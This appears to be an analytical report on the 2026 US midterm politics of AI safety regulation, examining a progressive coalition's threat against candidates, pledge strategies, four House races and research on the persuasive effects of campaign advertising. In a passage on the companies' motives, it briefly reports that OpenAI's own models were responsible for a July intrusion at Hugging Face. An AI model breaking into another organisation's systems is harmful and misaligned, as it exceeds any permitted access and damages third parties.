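On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals made more specific demands in a letter to the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, its Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and all other senators. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. The signatories included AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bores signed as an individual. Neither Guardrails Action nor Guardrails Alliance signed.

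The signatories cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI. They also wanted mandatory, independent evaluations of the models and the way companies develop them. Like the signatories of the June letter against preemption, they asked Congress for a federal floor. They called these demands the minimum for any federal framework, and said that measures such as whistleblower protections and further safety rules for children's chatbots also deserved attention.

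The Secure AI Project, one of the signatories, had criticised the Illinois law for letting a developer pass an audit by writing itself a weak framework. Standards written by the government would close that gap.

The signatories asked for less than Trump's allies had in May. They wanted more examination of models before deployment, but they did not ask for an official to authorise each release. A regulator can enforce a binding standard without such approval, by penalising a company if a model it has released breaches the standard. The signatories did not say which agency should write the standards or what they should contain.

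A senator who ignored the letter faced no stated penalty. Some signatories could not have threatened one, because US tax law bars charities such as Consumer Reports from campaigning for or against candidates. The open warning that Gold reported three weeks later therefore differed from the earlier demands. Public First had not told candidates what the consequences of a bad answer would be, and the other groups had relied on argument or embarrassment.

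### Public support and voting

A threat to mobilise voters depends on whether enough of them care about the issue when they vote. Polls show broad support for AI rules but are weaker evidence of how people will vote. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Newsweek, writing after the midterms, gives no polling dates, sample size or exact question. The 91 percent figure is also less impressive because almost anyone can support "guardrails", including Leading the Future's organisers, who said they wanted sensible ones.

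In the survey that Matsui (2025) and other House Democrats cited in November 2025, Gallup asked the slightly more specific question of whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security. Support was high in both parties, at 79 percent among Republicans and 88 percent among Democrats. The survey came before the summer's incidents, so support may have risen since.

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) gives the same party figures for keeping existing rules, and reports that 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans favour new regulation. If the questions are comparable, support for adding rules is at least 20 percentage points lower than support for keeping existing ones. The lower figures are more relevant to campaigns for a new federal law, and are still majorities in both parties.

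None of these polls shows how many people would vote against a candidate who opposed such a law. The best evidence that AI could move votes concerns data centres. NPR's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* reported in August that seven in ten Americans had opposed the construction of an AI data centre in a Gallup poll earlier in the year. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes two primary winners who had campaigned on the issue. Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's open House seat after running advertisements that promised to "stop data centers". Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Democratic Senate primary days after calling for state and federal moratoriums. Other issues may have decided both races, but the candidates evidently thought opposing data centres would help them.

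People may oppose a data centre because of its electricity use or the loss of farmland without having a view on how governments should test AI models. Taft noted polling in which environmental worries about data centres far outranked concerns about AI. Some politicians tried to connect the two issues. Sanders had proposed in March to halt data centre construction until Congress protected the public from AI's dangers, and El-Sayed wanted no more approvals "until we have federal-level guardrails". But according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided taking a position on Sanders's proposed pause in AI development, while midterm candidates across the political spectrum supported state-level pauses on data centres. A group that threatened politicians over frontier AI rules could cite widespread public support, but no evidence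 that the issue had cost anyone an election.

### The objection in The American Prospect

Some progressives thought Democrats were making a mistake by rushing to pass new AI safety laws. The day before the coalition wrote to the Senate, the left-wing magazine The American Prospect published *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, in which Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They argued that Coxon's warning had set off "mass panic", the worst conditions for making sound policy, and that Hubinger had added to it by putting the chance that AI could cause human extinction at more than 10 percent.

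Wimbish and Dayen also suspected that the alarm served the companies' interests. Amodei had just published an essay that called for the industry to slow down and suggested letting the largest AI companies coordinate openly. Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking antitrust law, so an exemption for AI safety could let them form a legal cartel. Wimbish and Dayen saw signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already forming one through a self-regulatory standards body. They added that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending their investors' money quickly and might want a slowdown for financial reasons.

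Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Joe Biden, supplied much of the legal argument. In Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026), she called on the government to enforce existing laws against AI companies. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports her argument that a 1934 Supreme Court decision had already outlawed a "race to the bottom" between competitors. On Khan's reasoning, if one developer gained customers by skipping safety tests and its rivals then skipped theirs to keep up, the commission could treat this as unfair competition without a new law.

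Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), argued that AI companies' proposals would all weaken ordinary law's hold over AI. The companies had asked for immunity from collusion laws, a special regulator for AI alone and preemption of state laws. Two other writers in the Prospect were more concerned with Congress's ability to judge what it was told. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wanted Congress to rebuild the technology assessment office it lost in 1995. Cooper (2026), in *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, asked for better evidence.

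Like the critics, the signatories of ARI's Senate letter distrusted the companies. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" but, unlike the critics, concluded that the government had to set them. They also opposed preemption and dismissed voluntary commitments as inadequate. Their proposal would therefore have denied the companies much of what Teachout feared they would get.

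The signatories had a good answer to the claim that existing law is enough. Lawsuits usually follow harm, and damages are a poor remedy for a catastrophe that kills many people. Khan's theory of unfair competition might let regulators act earlier, but they would first need to know which companies had skipped which tests. The signatories pointed out that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. Mandatory evaluations would give regulators some of the information they need to enforce the laws Khan wanted to use, and provide some of the evidence Cooper wanted.

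The critics had better grounds for suspecting the companies' motives. OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory safety requirements while its president helped to fund Leading the Future, and a company that helps to write a law may shape it to keep its own compliance costs low. But a company can also benefit from a real danger. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, found the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, so OpenAI's marketing did not invent the incident.

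Khan wanted new legislation as well as investigations and enforcement of existing laws, IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026) reports. On 4 October she called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). When Guardrails Action's letter became public three days later, a Democrat who did not want to commit to new rules could still quote the Prospect's warning about panic, but could not claim Khan's support for relying on existing law alone.

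## The letter of 7 October 2026: its demands and its threat

Gold reported that Guardrails Action wanted politicians to commit to AI safety regulations, and that it warned those who did not would face "active, mobilized opposition". Her headline calls the senders "progressive groups" and mentions "demands", so the coalition probably asked for more than one thing.

It is unclear which groups signed the letter, which politicians received it, what the separate demands were, how a politician was supposed to make the commitment, and whether there was a deadline.

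Other documents from 2026 cannot fill these gaps. Check My Ads lists Guardrails Action among the signatories of the June letter against federal preemption, and the coalition very likely still opposed preemption in October. But that does not show that it required candidates to oppose preemption to avoid its opposition. The demands in the September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), came from other groups, as did the AI dividend in the AI Pact and Guardrails Alliance's emphasis on workers' rights.

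Gold's headline mentions candidates, but her summary mentions politicians, a wider group. About two-thirds of senators were not on the ballot in November 2026, and some had terms running until January 2031. If the coalition wrote to them too, it must have meant to oppose them in a later election or to pressure them in other ways, such as protests and calls to their offices.

### What a commitment could require

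A promise to support AI safety regulation can commit a lawmaker to almost nothing. A candidate could put a sentence on a campaign website and never mention the subject again. A firmer promise would be to co-sponsor a particular bill, or to vote against any bill that lacked certain protections. The firmest would apply even when party leaders wanted a compromise.

The consequences for AI companies vary just as much. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) described several proposals circulating in the week of the letter. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, had previewed a bill to create a federal agency that would set standards, along with an "emergency switch" for the government to shut down models. A company would have to meet the agency's standards and be able to withdraw a model already in use. Lori Trahan, the co-author of the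 House preemption draft, published a separate bill focused on liability, an approach that generally leaves safety decisions to companies but makes them pay for harm. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban artificial superintelligence.

A supporter of any of these bills could claim to have committed to AI safety regulation. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, could claim the same, because he said that week that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Even Leading the Future says it supports federal regulation, as Curi noted on the day of the letter. Unless the coalition defined the commitment much more precisely than Gold's summary suggests, a candidate backed by the AI industry could have made that commitment without changing their position.

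### Why a candidate might give in

The coalition threatened to oppose candidates who did not meet its demands. Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued that a conditional threat like this also needs an assurance. Its targets must believe that they will be spared if they comply, or they have no reason to do so.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Let *r* be the chance that the group attacks a candidate who refuses, *c* the chance that it attacks one who complies, *H* the harm an attack would do, and *K* the cost of complying. A candidate who cares only about winning should comply if

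(*r* − *c*) × *H* > *K*

Suppose a candidate expects an attack to lower her vote share by two percentage points. She thinks the chance of an attack is 30 percent if she refuses and 20 percent if she complies. Complying then reduces her expected loss by 0.2 points. If she expects complying to provoke industry advertising that lowers her share by half a point, she would do better to refuse.

The group can improve its chances by making its attacks more damaging, which a larger budget helps with, or by attacking only candidates who refuse. The latter depends on a clear condition and a reputation for leaving candidates alone once they have met it.

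### Could anyone check who had complied?

A group cannot reliably punish candidates for refusing its demands if it cannot tell who has refused. An answer to "Will you commit to AI safety regulations?" is much harder to check than an answer to "Will you vote against any bill that ends Illinois's audit requirement?" The second question has a yes or no answer, which journalists can later compare with the member's vote. The coalition might have attached a more precise question, but none is known.

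The coalition would also have had to decide whether to treat silence as a refusal, since many campaigns ignore letters from interest groups. The two main parties had roughly 900 candidates for the 435 House seats and about 35 Senate seats being contested. Sorting even the candidates in competitive races by whether they had committed would have taken much of the four weeks left before the election.

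A public list would have solved part of this problem by letting candidates see where they stood and voters correct mistakes. Guardrails Action is not known to have published one.

### Could the coalition do enough damage?

Guardrails Action's budget and membership are unknown, so its own power to punish candidates is hard to judge. The best available measure is spending by its allied super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. On the morning of the letter, the super PAC announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates backed by Leading the Future, an average of $400,000 each.

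That was a meaningful amount for a House race. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), the two biggest AI political committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates by the end of June, or about $1.1 million per candidate. Roughly $21 million of that went to the fight over Alex Bores in Manhattan, and without him the average was nearer $600,000.

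The Alliance could therefore trouble a candidate it attacked, but it could afford to attack very few. With three targets among 900 candidates, the average risk was about one in 300. The risk was higher in the few dozen closest races, but most candidates had good reason to expect no attack.

The word "mobilized" suggests that the coalition was relying on people at least as much as on advertising. Volunteers who knock on doors or persuade fellow union members cost much less than television time. A commentator quoted in WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* took a similar view of the letter that Trump's allies sent in May, doubting that it would "by itself move things" and giving more weight to a coalition that had money, worked within the states and could talk to church groups. A progressive coalition might do the same through unions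 and campus groups, but without a list of Guardrails Action's members, nobody can say whether it had that reach.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had just withdrawn a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers, Curi reported. She described Guardrails Alliance as "instrumental" in rallying such workers. The donation was about twenty times the Alliance's new advertising budget. But Brockman runs a company that depends on scarce researchers, who can leave for a competitor, while most candidates for Congress do not depend on them.

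### The problem of timing

The letter became public 27 days before the election. Some people could already have voted, because federal law requires states to send ballots to military and overseas voters at least 45 days before a federal election. Nearly all the primaries were also over.

This weakened the coalition's leverage over Democrats. Progressives can use a primary to replace a Democrat they dislike with one they prefer, but in most general elections, opposing the Democrat only helps the Republican. A Democrat in a close race might reasonably have doubted that a progressive coalition would risk control of the House over an unanswered letter about AI.

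Republicans had a different reason to ignore it. Most progressive groups were going to oppose them anyway, and a commitment on AI would have done little to reduce that opposition. In the calculation above, *r* and *c* were both close to 1. A Republican might still have wanted to avoid extra advertising about AI, but would have needed some assurance that the commitment would prevent it.

The threat made the most sense in a heavily Democratic seat where both general-election candidates were on the left, because progressives could oppose one without handing the seat to a Republican. This can happen in California, where the top two primary candidates advance regardless of party. Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, a Democrat and one of the Alliance's three targets, faced the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres in such a contest.

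Elsewhere, the warning may have been more useful for the 2028 primaries. An incumbent who ignored the letter in October 2026 could face a challenger who quoted it eighteen months later. That would require the coalition to keep records and stay active long after the midterms.

### Would a commitment have kept a candidate safe?

Curi described Guardrails Alliance's advertising as aimed at candidates who were receiving support from AI industry political committees. The Alliance did not choose its targets based on who had refused to support regulation. Candidates cannot control whether these committees support them, so someone who had given Guardrails Action every promise it wanted could still have attracted the Alliance's opposition if Leading the Future bought advertisements on their behalf.

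The coalition might have kept its side of the bargain even if the super PAC attacked, but the two groups' names are so similar that few campaign managers would have found that reassuring. Guardrails Action could have reduced the confusion by publicly explaining how its demands related to the super PAC's choice of targets. The Alliance could have let candidates clear themselves by publicly rejecting the industry's help, as the Tech Oversight Project had asked Gomez and others to do in April. There is no record that either group did so.

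### The opposing threat

Candidates also had to consider how the AI industry might respond if they complied. On 18 September, Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) reported a complaint that candidates were avoiding a popular issue "for fear of unleashing attack ads from super PACs". The day before Bores lost his primary in June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quoted an observer who believed the AI groups were "rewriting the playbook" for industry influence in Washington and the states.

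The industry's threat was more credible than the coalition's because Leading the Future had already spent heavily against Bores and could do the same in many districts at once. A candidate who feared both sides would normally have worried more about the industry, which had more money.

Public First's money partly offset this danger. Axios reported in June that the group had promised that officials who backed AI safeguards would not stand alone, which made it less risky to comply with demands like those of Guardrails Action. A Democrat who feared the industry's advertisements may have found that promise more persuasive than the coalition's warning. But the protection was far from complete, since Public First's backing had not saved Bores.

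Many Democrats had already spoken in favour of regulation by October, so the coalition may have collected promises mainly from politicians who would have made them without a threat.

### The Taxpayer Protection Pledge

Americans for Tax Reform, a group led by the conservative activist Grover Norquist, solved the problem of a vague condition with its Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which it began asking candidates to sign in 1986. Federal candidates who sign promise to oppose any increase in income tax rates for individuals or businesses. They also promise to oppose any net reduction in deductions and credits unless Congress cuts rates by the same amount.

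Without the second promise, a member could leave tax rates alone and still collect more money by abolishing deductions. The signed pledge is public and applies for as long as the politician holds the office. Opponents usually need only the pledge and a signer's votes on tax bills to accuse the signer of breaking it.

Candidates who refused or broke the pledge risked punishment in Republican primaries. In the 1988 presidential race, Bob Dole declined to sign it shortly before the New Hampshire primary. George H. W. Bush attacked him over taxes and won the state. Bush later promised "no new taxes" at the party's convention, but agreed to a tax increase in 1990. In 1992 he faced a primary challenge from Pat Buchanan and then lost the general election. Republicans remembered the broken promise, though the weak economy and a strong third candidate also hurt him.

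By 2011, more than 230 members of the House and about 40 senators had signed the Americans for Tax Reform pledge. The group did not need to outspend each of them, because a primary challenger could use a broken pledge without being asked, and conservative donors could see which candidate to help. Signers who kept their word could also reasonably expect to be safe, at least on taxes.

Even this pledge was open to interpretation. On 1 January 2013, Congress voted to keep most of the tax cuts from George W. Bush's presidency but let the top income tax rate rise. The cuts had expired hours earlier, so Norquist's group treated the vote as a tax cut, not a violation. Having written the pledge, the group could also decide how strictly to read it, and its reading avoided a fight with the 85 House Republicans who supported the bill.

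Guardrails Action could easily copy much of this, but AI safety is a harder subject for a pledge. A member either votes to raise a tax rate or does not, but there is no comparable number for how safe a frontier model is. The closest equivalent would be a promise about a specific legal provision, such as opposing any federal law that does not require independent evaluation. Even then, a company and a safety group could disagree about what counts as independent.

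Legislators who sign the tax pledge also promise to block tax increases, which a minority can often do, whereas passing AI regulation requires a majority and usually a compromise. A signer could sincerely support regulation for years without getting any passed, and voters would struggle to tell that person from one who never meant it. A promise to vote against preemption would be closer to Norquist's model, because a single recorded vote could break it.

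### Fairshake in 2024

The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, succeeded with a much less precise condition. Most of its money came from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. Candidates did not have to sign anything. They could infer what the industry wanted from which politicians it supported and opposed, and from the grades that Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group backed by Coinbase, gave politicians for their records.

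Fairshake made its first large example of Katie Porter, a Democratic representative running for the Senate in California. Before the March primary, it spent about $10 million on advertisements that attacked her honesty and did not mention cryptocurrency. She came third with about 15 percent of the vote, roughly half the share of each of the two candidates who advanced, so the advertisements probably did not decide the outcome. But other politicians saw the cryptocurrency industry spend that much against someone who was not among its most prominent critics.

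In the general election, the Fairshake network spent about $40 million in Ohio to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost by less than four points. Donald Trump won Ohio by about eleven, so the state's Republican lean could explain the defeat on its own. The money may still have decided such a close race, but nobody can show that it did.

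The network also rewarded friendly politicians in both parties. It spent about $10 million each on the Democratic Senate candidates Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, who both won. A conditional threat needs to come with an assurance, and this spending showed Democrats that the industry that had just helped to remove Brown would also help members of his party who supported its agenda.

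In June 2025, the Senate voted 68 to 30 to pass the industry's favoured bill on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Eighteen Democrats voted for it, including Gallego and Slotkin. Some would have supported the bill anyway, since Fairshake looked for candidates who already agreed with it. But nearly all members must have known what had happened to Brown when they voted.

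Leading the Future could afford to copy this model, but Guardrails Action made its threat with much less money and only a month to build a reputation. The tax pledge is probably the better model for such a group, because voters and primary challengers can enforce a clear promise without spending much. But Norquist had years to make refusing the pledge politically damaging, and most primary voters in his party already agreed with him about taxes.

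### Replies and criticism

There is no known direct reply to the letter from any candidate, either party's leadership or Leading the Future, and no politician is known to have made the commitment because of it. Some recipients may have answered privately, and a campaign that wanted to avoid the subject had little reason to draw attention to the warning by responding publicly.

Hashim and Irwin reported that in the same week OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom said the company had punished them for putting safety first, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence. They also included two criticisms of AI politics that are relevant to the coalition's approach, although neither was a reply to the letter.

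Séb Krier of Google DeepMind was disappointed that parts of the AI policy world had "felt so comfortable with populism" and were willing to sacrifice important norms to get what they wanted. Voters and interest groups constantly threaten to oppose politicians over policies, and doing so does not in itself break a democratic norm. Krier's concern is stronger if campaigners reward slogans. A candidate who promises "AI safety" under pressure may know little about model evaluations, and may later support a bad bill because its title fits the promise.

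Adam Thierer, a critic of state AI regulation, responded to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, by predicting "no compromise" on national AI rules unless she took preemption seriously. If he was right, a progressive group demanding both strong federal rules and no preemption could win promises from many Democrats and still get no law. A narrower demand, such as that any federal law keep independent audits, would leave legislators more room to negotiate with Republicans.

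## The races Guardrails Alliance spent in and how they ended, October and November 2026

In the 2026 general election, Guardrails Alliance paid for advertising against four House candidates Leading the Future had supported. All four appear to have lost. Three were Republicans in competitive districts, in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The fourth was a Los Angeles Democrat facing a House ethics review. The Alliance's spending was probably a minor reason for these results.

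### The size of the budget

On 7 October, the day the Guardrails Action letter became public, the Alliance announced $1.2 million in spending against Aaron Flint in Montana, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez in California. Curi reported that these were its first general-election purchases and that the money was for digital, YouTube and streaming television advertisements. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the Alliance also spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

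If the Alliance spent everything it announced, it spent about $1.8 million on the four races. It had less than $400,000 in cash at the end of June, so it would have needed at least another $1.4 million over the summer and autumn.

Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million, about 117 times the $1.2 million budget that the Alliance announced in October. But it was spreading that money over dozens of races, so the gap in a single district was much smaller. Leading the Future's Republican super PAC, American Mission, spent $590,428 supporting Flint, according to Stan. Split evenly three ways, the Alliance's budget would have put $400,000 into that race, about two-thirds as much.

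Both sums were small for a contested House race. Outside groups spent $1.33 billion on House races in 2026, or about $3 million a race on average, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, which draws on FEC filings. Most of that money went to the minority of seats that either party could win. The Alliance's $1.8 million was about 0.14 percent of the total.

It is unclear what the Alliance's advertisements said. The Alliance said it chose the first three candidates because the AI industry supported them, but its advertisements may have made a different argument. The industry's own groups often campaigned on issues other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, covered more than 300 online video campaigns. One campaign, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a candidate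 in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who responded to either message were expressing a view about Trump rather than AI.

### Montana's 1st district: Aaron Flint

Montana's western district became an open seat in March, when its Republican representative, Ryan Zinke, announced he would not run again. Zinke had won it by about eight points in 2024. He chose Flint, a veteran and radio host, as his successor, and Trump endorsed Flint. The Democrat was Sam Forstag, a 32-year-old union leader and smokejumper (a firefighter who parachutes in to fight wildfires). Both parties' House campaign committees identified the race as competitive, according to Ballotpedia's *DCCC and NRCC both target open seat in Montana's 1st Congressional District*.

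AI entered the campaign through the issue of data centres. In a televised debate on 13 October, each candidate accused the other of being too soft on them, according to Montana Free Press' *Sparks fly between Flint and Forstag in MT-01 debate* (2026). The AI industry's largest super PAC network was therefore supporting Flint, who wanted voters to see him as tough on data centres. The Alliance could have used that contradiction against him, but voters who disliked data centres might still have concluded that both men agreed with them.

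Forstag spoke mainly about the cost of living. *Democrat Sam Forstag Declares Victory in Montana’s Western U.S. House Race* (Thomas, 2026) reports that former Republican officials, including former governor Marc Racicot, endorsed him. In the last fundraising quarter, he raised nearly $1 million more than Flint. That advantage was more than twice what the Alliance would have spent on each race if it had split its budget evenly, and Forstag's campaign could decide how to use the money.

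Polls showed a toss-up in the final weeks of the race. Flint conceded around midnight on election night, and by 12:50 a.m. Forstag led by nine points. Flathead County, the district's largest Republican stronghold, was still counting, so the final margin was probably smaller. Montana had last elected a Democrat to the House in 1994, the year Forstag was born, according to Montana Free Press' *Democrat Sam Forstag claims victory over Flint in Western House flip* (2026).

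### Arizona's 1st district: Jay Feely

Feely, a former professional football player, had Trump's endorsement and won the Republican primary in July. The incumbent, David Schweikert, had given up the seat to run unsuccessfully for governor. Republicans hoped to keep the House partly by winning this district, which covers Scottsdale and part of Phoenix, according to Reuters' *Ex-NFL player Feely projected to win Arizona’s first district U.S. House primary* (2026).

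The Democrat, Amish Shah, is a doctor and former state legislator who lost to Schweikert by about four points in 2024. This time his opponent was not an incumbent, and the year was much better for his party. A swing of just over two points to the Democrats would have reversed the 2024 result.

Gersony (2026) reported in *Amish Shah declares win in Scottsdale-area US House race* that Shah declared victory on 4 November. A candidate's declaration is weaker evidence than a certified count, and it does not establish the margin. The margin matters because a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising could plausibly have decided a very close race.

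### California's 34th district: Jimmy Gomez

Gomez had held this seat in central and eastern Los Angeles since 2017. Angela Gonzales-Torres, his 31-year-old democratic socialist challenger, promised to tax billionaires and get "big money out of politics". Leading the Future's support for Gomez gave her an obvious example of the big money she opposed.

Gomez led his challenger 46 percent to 30.7 percent in the June primary. In the count released the day after the general election, she led 59.24 percent to 40.76 percent, according to MyNewsLA's *31-Year-Old Democratic Socialist Defeats Rep. Jimmy Gomez* (2026). Gomez conceded that afternoon.

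Part of the change came because the other four primary candidates, who had shared about 23 percent of the vote, were no longer on the ballot. But even if all their supporters had moved to Gonzales-Torres, she would have reached only 54 percent. Gomez's share fell by five points although he had fewer opponents, so some of his primary voters must have left him or stayed at home, or the people who voted only in November must have been much less favourable to him.

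Gomez faced a more serious problem between the two votes. On 17 August, the House ethics committee announced that it was reviewing allegations of sexual misconduct against him. *Newcomer Gonzales-Torres defeats incumbent in California's 34th Congressional District race* (Rynning, 2026) also includes the allegations in its summary of the result. Ballotpedia added the contest to its list of battleground races on 28 August, almost six weeks before the Alliance announced any spending there.

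The Alliance may have added to Gonzales-Torres's lead by paying to show her message to people her campaign could not afford to reach. But she won by more than 18 points, and a misconduct review gave voters a reason unrelated to AI to abandon the incumbent. Of the four races, this one is the least useful test of the Alliance's power, although it is the only one in which the group helped remove a sitting member.

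### North Carolina's 1st district: Laurie Buckhout

Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Buckhout win her Republican primary in the rural north-east of North Carolina. The Alliance spent its $612,000 later, when she was running against the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The Alliance spent more on Buckhout over the year than its rival did, but the two groups were not necessarily buying advertisements at the same time.

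Davis had beaten Buckhout by less than two points in 2024. Republican state legislators redrew the district in October 2025 to make it harder for him to hold, so his re-election was a more surprising Democratic victory than Shah's.

HMP, the main super PAC for House Democrats, also opposed Buckhout. It spent $268.1 million nationally, an average of about $4.5 million a race, and Semblen lists North Carolina's 1st district third among the 60 races where it spent most. HMP therefore probably spent several times as much as the Alliance in this race, and it would almost certainly have opposed Buckhout whatever she or her donors thought about AI.

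### Research on how advertising moves votes

Four favourable results are weak evidence of influence when a group chooses its own targets. If each of the four candidates had a 60 percent chance of losing without the Alliance, and the races were independent, all four would lose about 13 percent of the time. The chance would be higher in practice, because a national swing towards Democrats would hurt all three Republicans at once.

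Comparing budgets does not solve the problem either. Semblen found that the better-funded side won 330 of the 366 called races between two nominees, but warned that incumbents and favourites raise more money. Donors and super PACs like to back likely winners. Researchers therefore look for cases where similar voters received different amounts of advertising for reasons unrelated to how they were going to vote.

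The cleanest way to create such a difference is to assign the advertisements at random. In January 2006, Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomised when each media market received television advertisements for the Texas governor Rick Perry, whose campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio. They reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that a heavy week of television raised Perry's support by about five percentage points, but that nearly all of the gain had disappeared a week later.

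An effect that large could decide a close House race if it came just before the vote. But Perry was advertising ten months before the election, when voters had heard little from his opponents. In October 2026 the Alliance had to compete with both parties, their super PACs and the candidates themselves, so voters were likely to respond less to its messages.

Evidence from general elections suggests that late persuasion is difficult. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect on vote choice was zero. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before election day. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and home visits, and few tested television or online advertising, so the result applies only loosely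 to what the Alliance bought.

Kalla and Broockman also described an exception that fits the Alliance's cause well. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights campaign identified voters who supported abortion rights and told them that the incumbent, Gordon Smith, did not. Some of those voters turned against him. An AI safety group could find people who want strict rules and tell them who is funding a candidate. This takes time and good data on individual voters, which a group that announces its first advertisements four weeks before an election may not have. It also works only if those people care enough about AI to change their vote.

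*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. The researchers showed some participants a political advertisement and others an unrelated one, then asked how they would vote. The political advertisements moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish confidently from zero. Attack advertisements had about the same effect as positive ones.

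By that figure, Flint would have lost roughly 0.7 points if every voter in the Montana district had seen an Alliance advertisement and reacted like the average participant. If all the voters he lost had switched to Forstag, the gap between the two candidates would have changed by 1.4 points. Forstag led by nine points on election night.

But voters knew far more about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016 than most Montanans knew about Flint, so an advertisement about him had more room to change opinions. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied this difference in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), which covers races from president to state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. One of their methods compares neighbouring counties in different television markets. Their residents are often much alike but see different advertisements because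 their stations broadcast from different cities. Advertising had much larger effects in lower-level races than in presidential ones, mainly because it persuaded people rather than bringing more partisans out to vote.

In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti applied a similar method to presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2012. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in one party's advertising advantage, a large but not unusual difference between counties, widened its lead by about half a percentage point. Even if the effect were several times larger in a House race, the Alliance would have needed a large advantage in total advertising to shift the margin by a few points, and it paid for only a small part of the advertising voters saw.

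The closest match to the Alliance's choice of media is a 2020 digital campaign against Trump, on which an outside group spent $8.9 million over eight months. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, randomly assigned people in five battleground states to see the advertisements or not. Average turnout did not change, but turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. The experiment could not measure whether anyone switched candidates.

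Few voters had heard of the Alliance, which was an advantage. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attacks by unknown groups were more persuasive than the same attacks by a candidate. The advantage disappeared when people learned who had paid for the group's advertisements. Being unknown probably helped Leading the Future's blandly named affiliates at least as much.

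Together, these studies suggest that an effect of a point or less is more likely than one of several points. An effect that small would not explain the results in Los Angeles or, based on the early count, Montana. It could have decided the race in Arizona, if Shah's lead was very narrow, or in North Carolina, where Davis's previous margin was under two points. Even in those two races, the Alliance's contribution would be hard to separate from HMP's.

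### The national tallies

Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, looked at the competitive races in which cryptocurrency or AI super PACs had spent money. By the morning of 4 November, news organisations had called 12 of them, and the side these groups preferred had lost nine. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. On her tracker's *Election results* page, White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party.

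Much more of the losing money came from the crypto industry than from AI. The crypto industry spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown, whom it had helped to defeat in 2024, from returning to the Senate for Ohio, but Brown won. The AI spending that White itemises in the nine losses comes to only about $7 million, more than half of it in a single Senate race in South Carolina. Three of the nine losses, in Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin, involved no AI money in her account.

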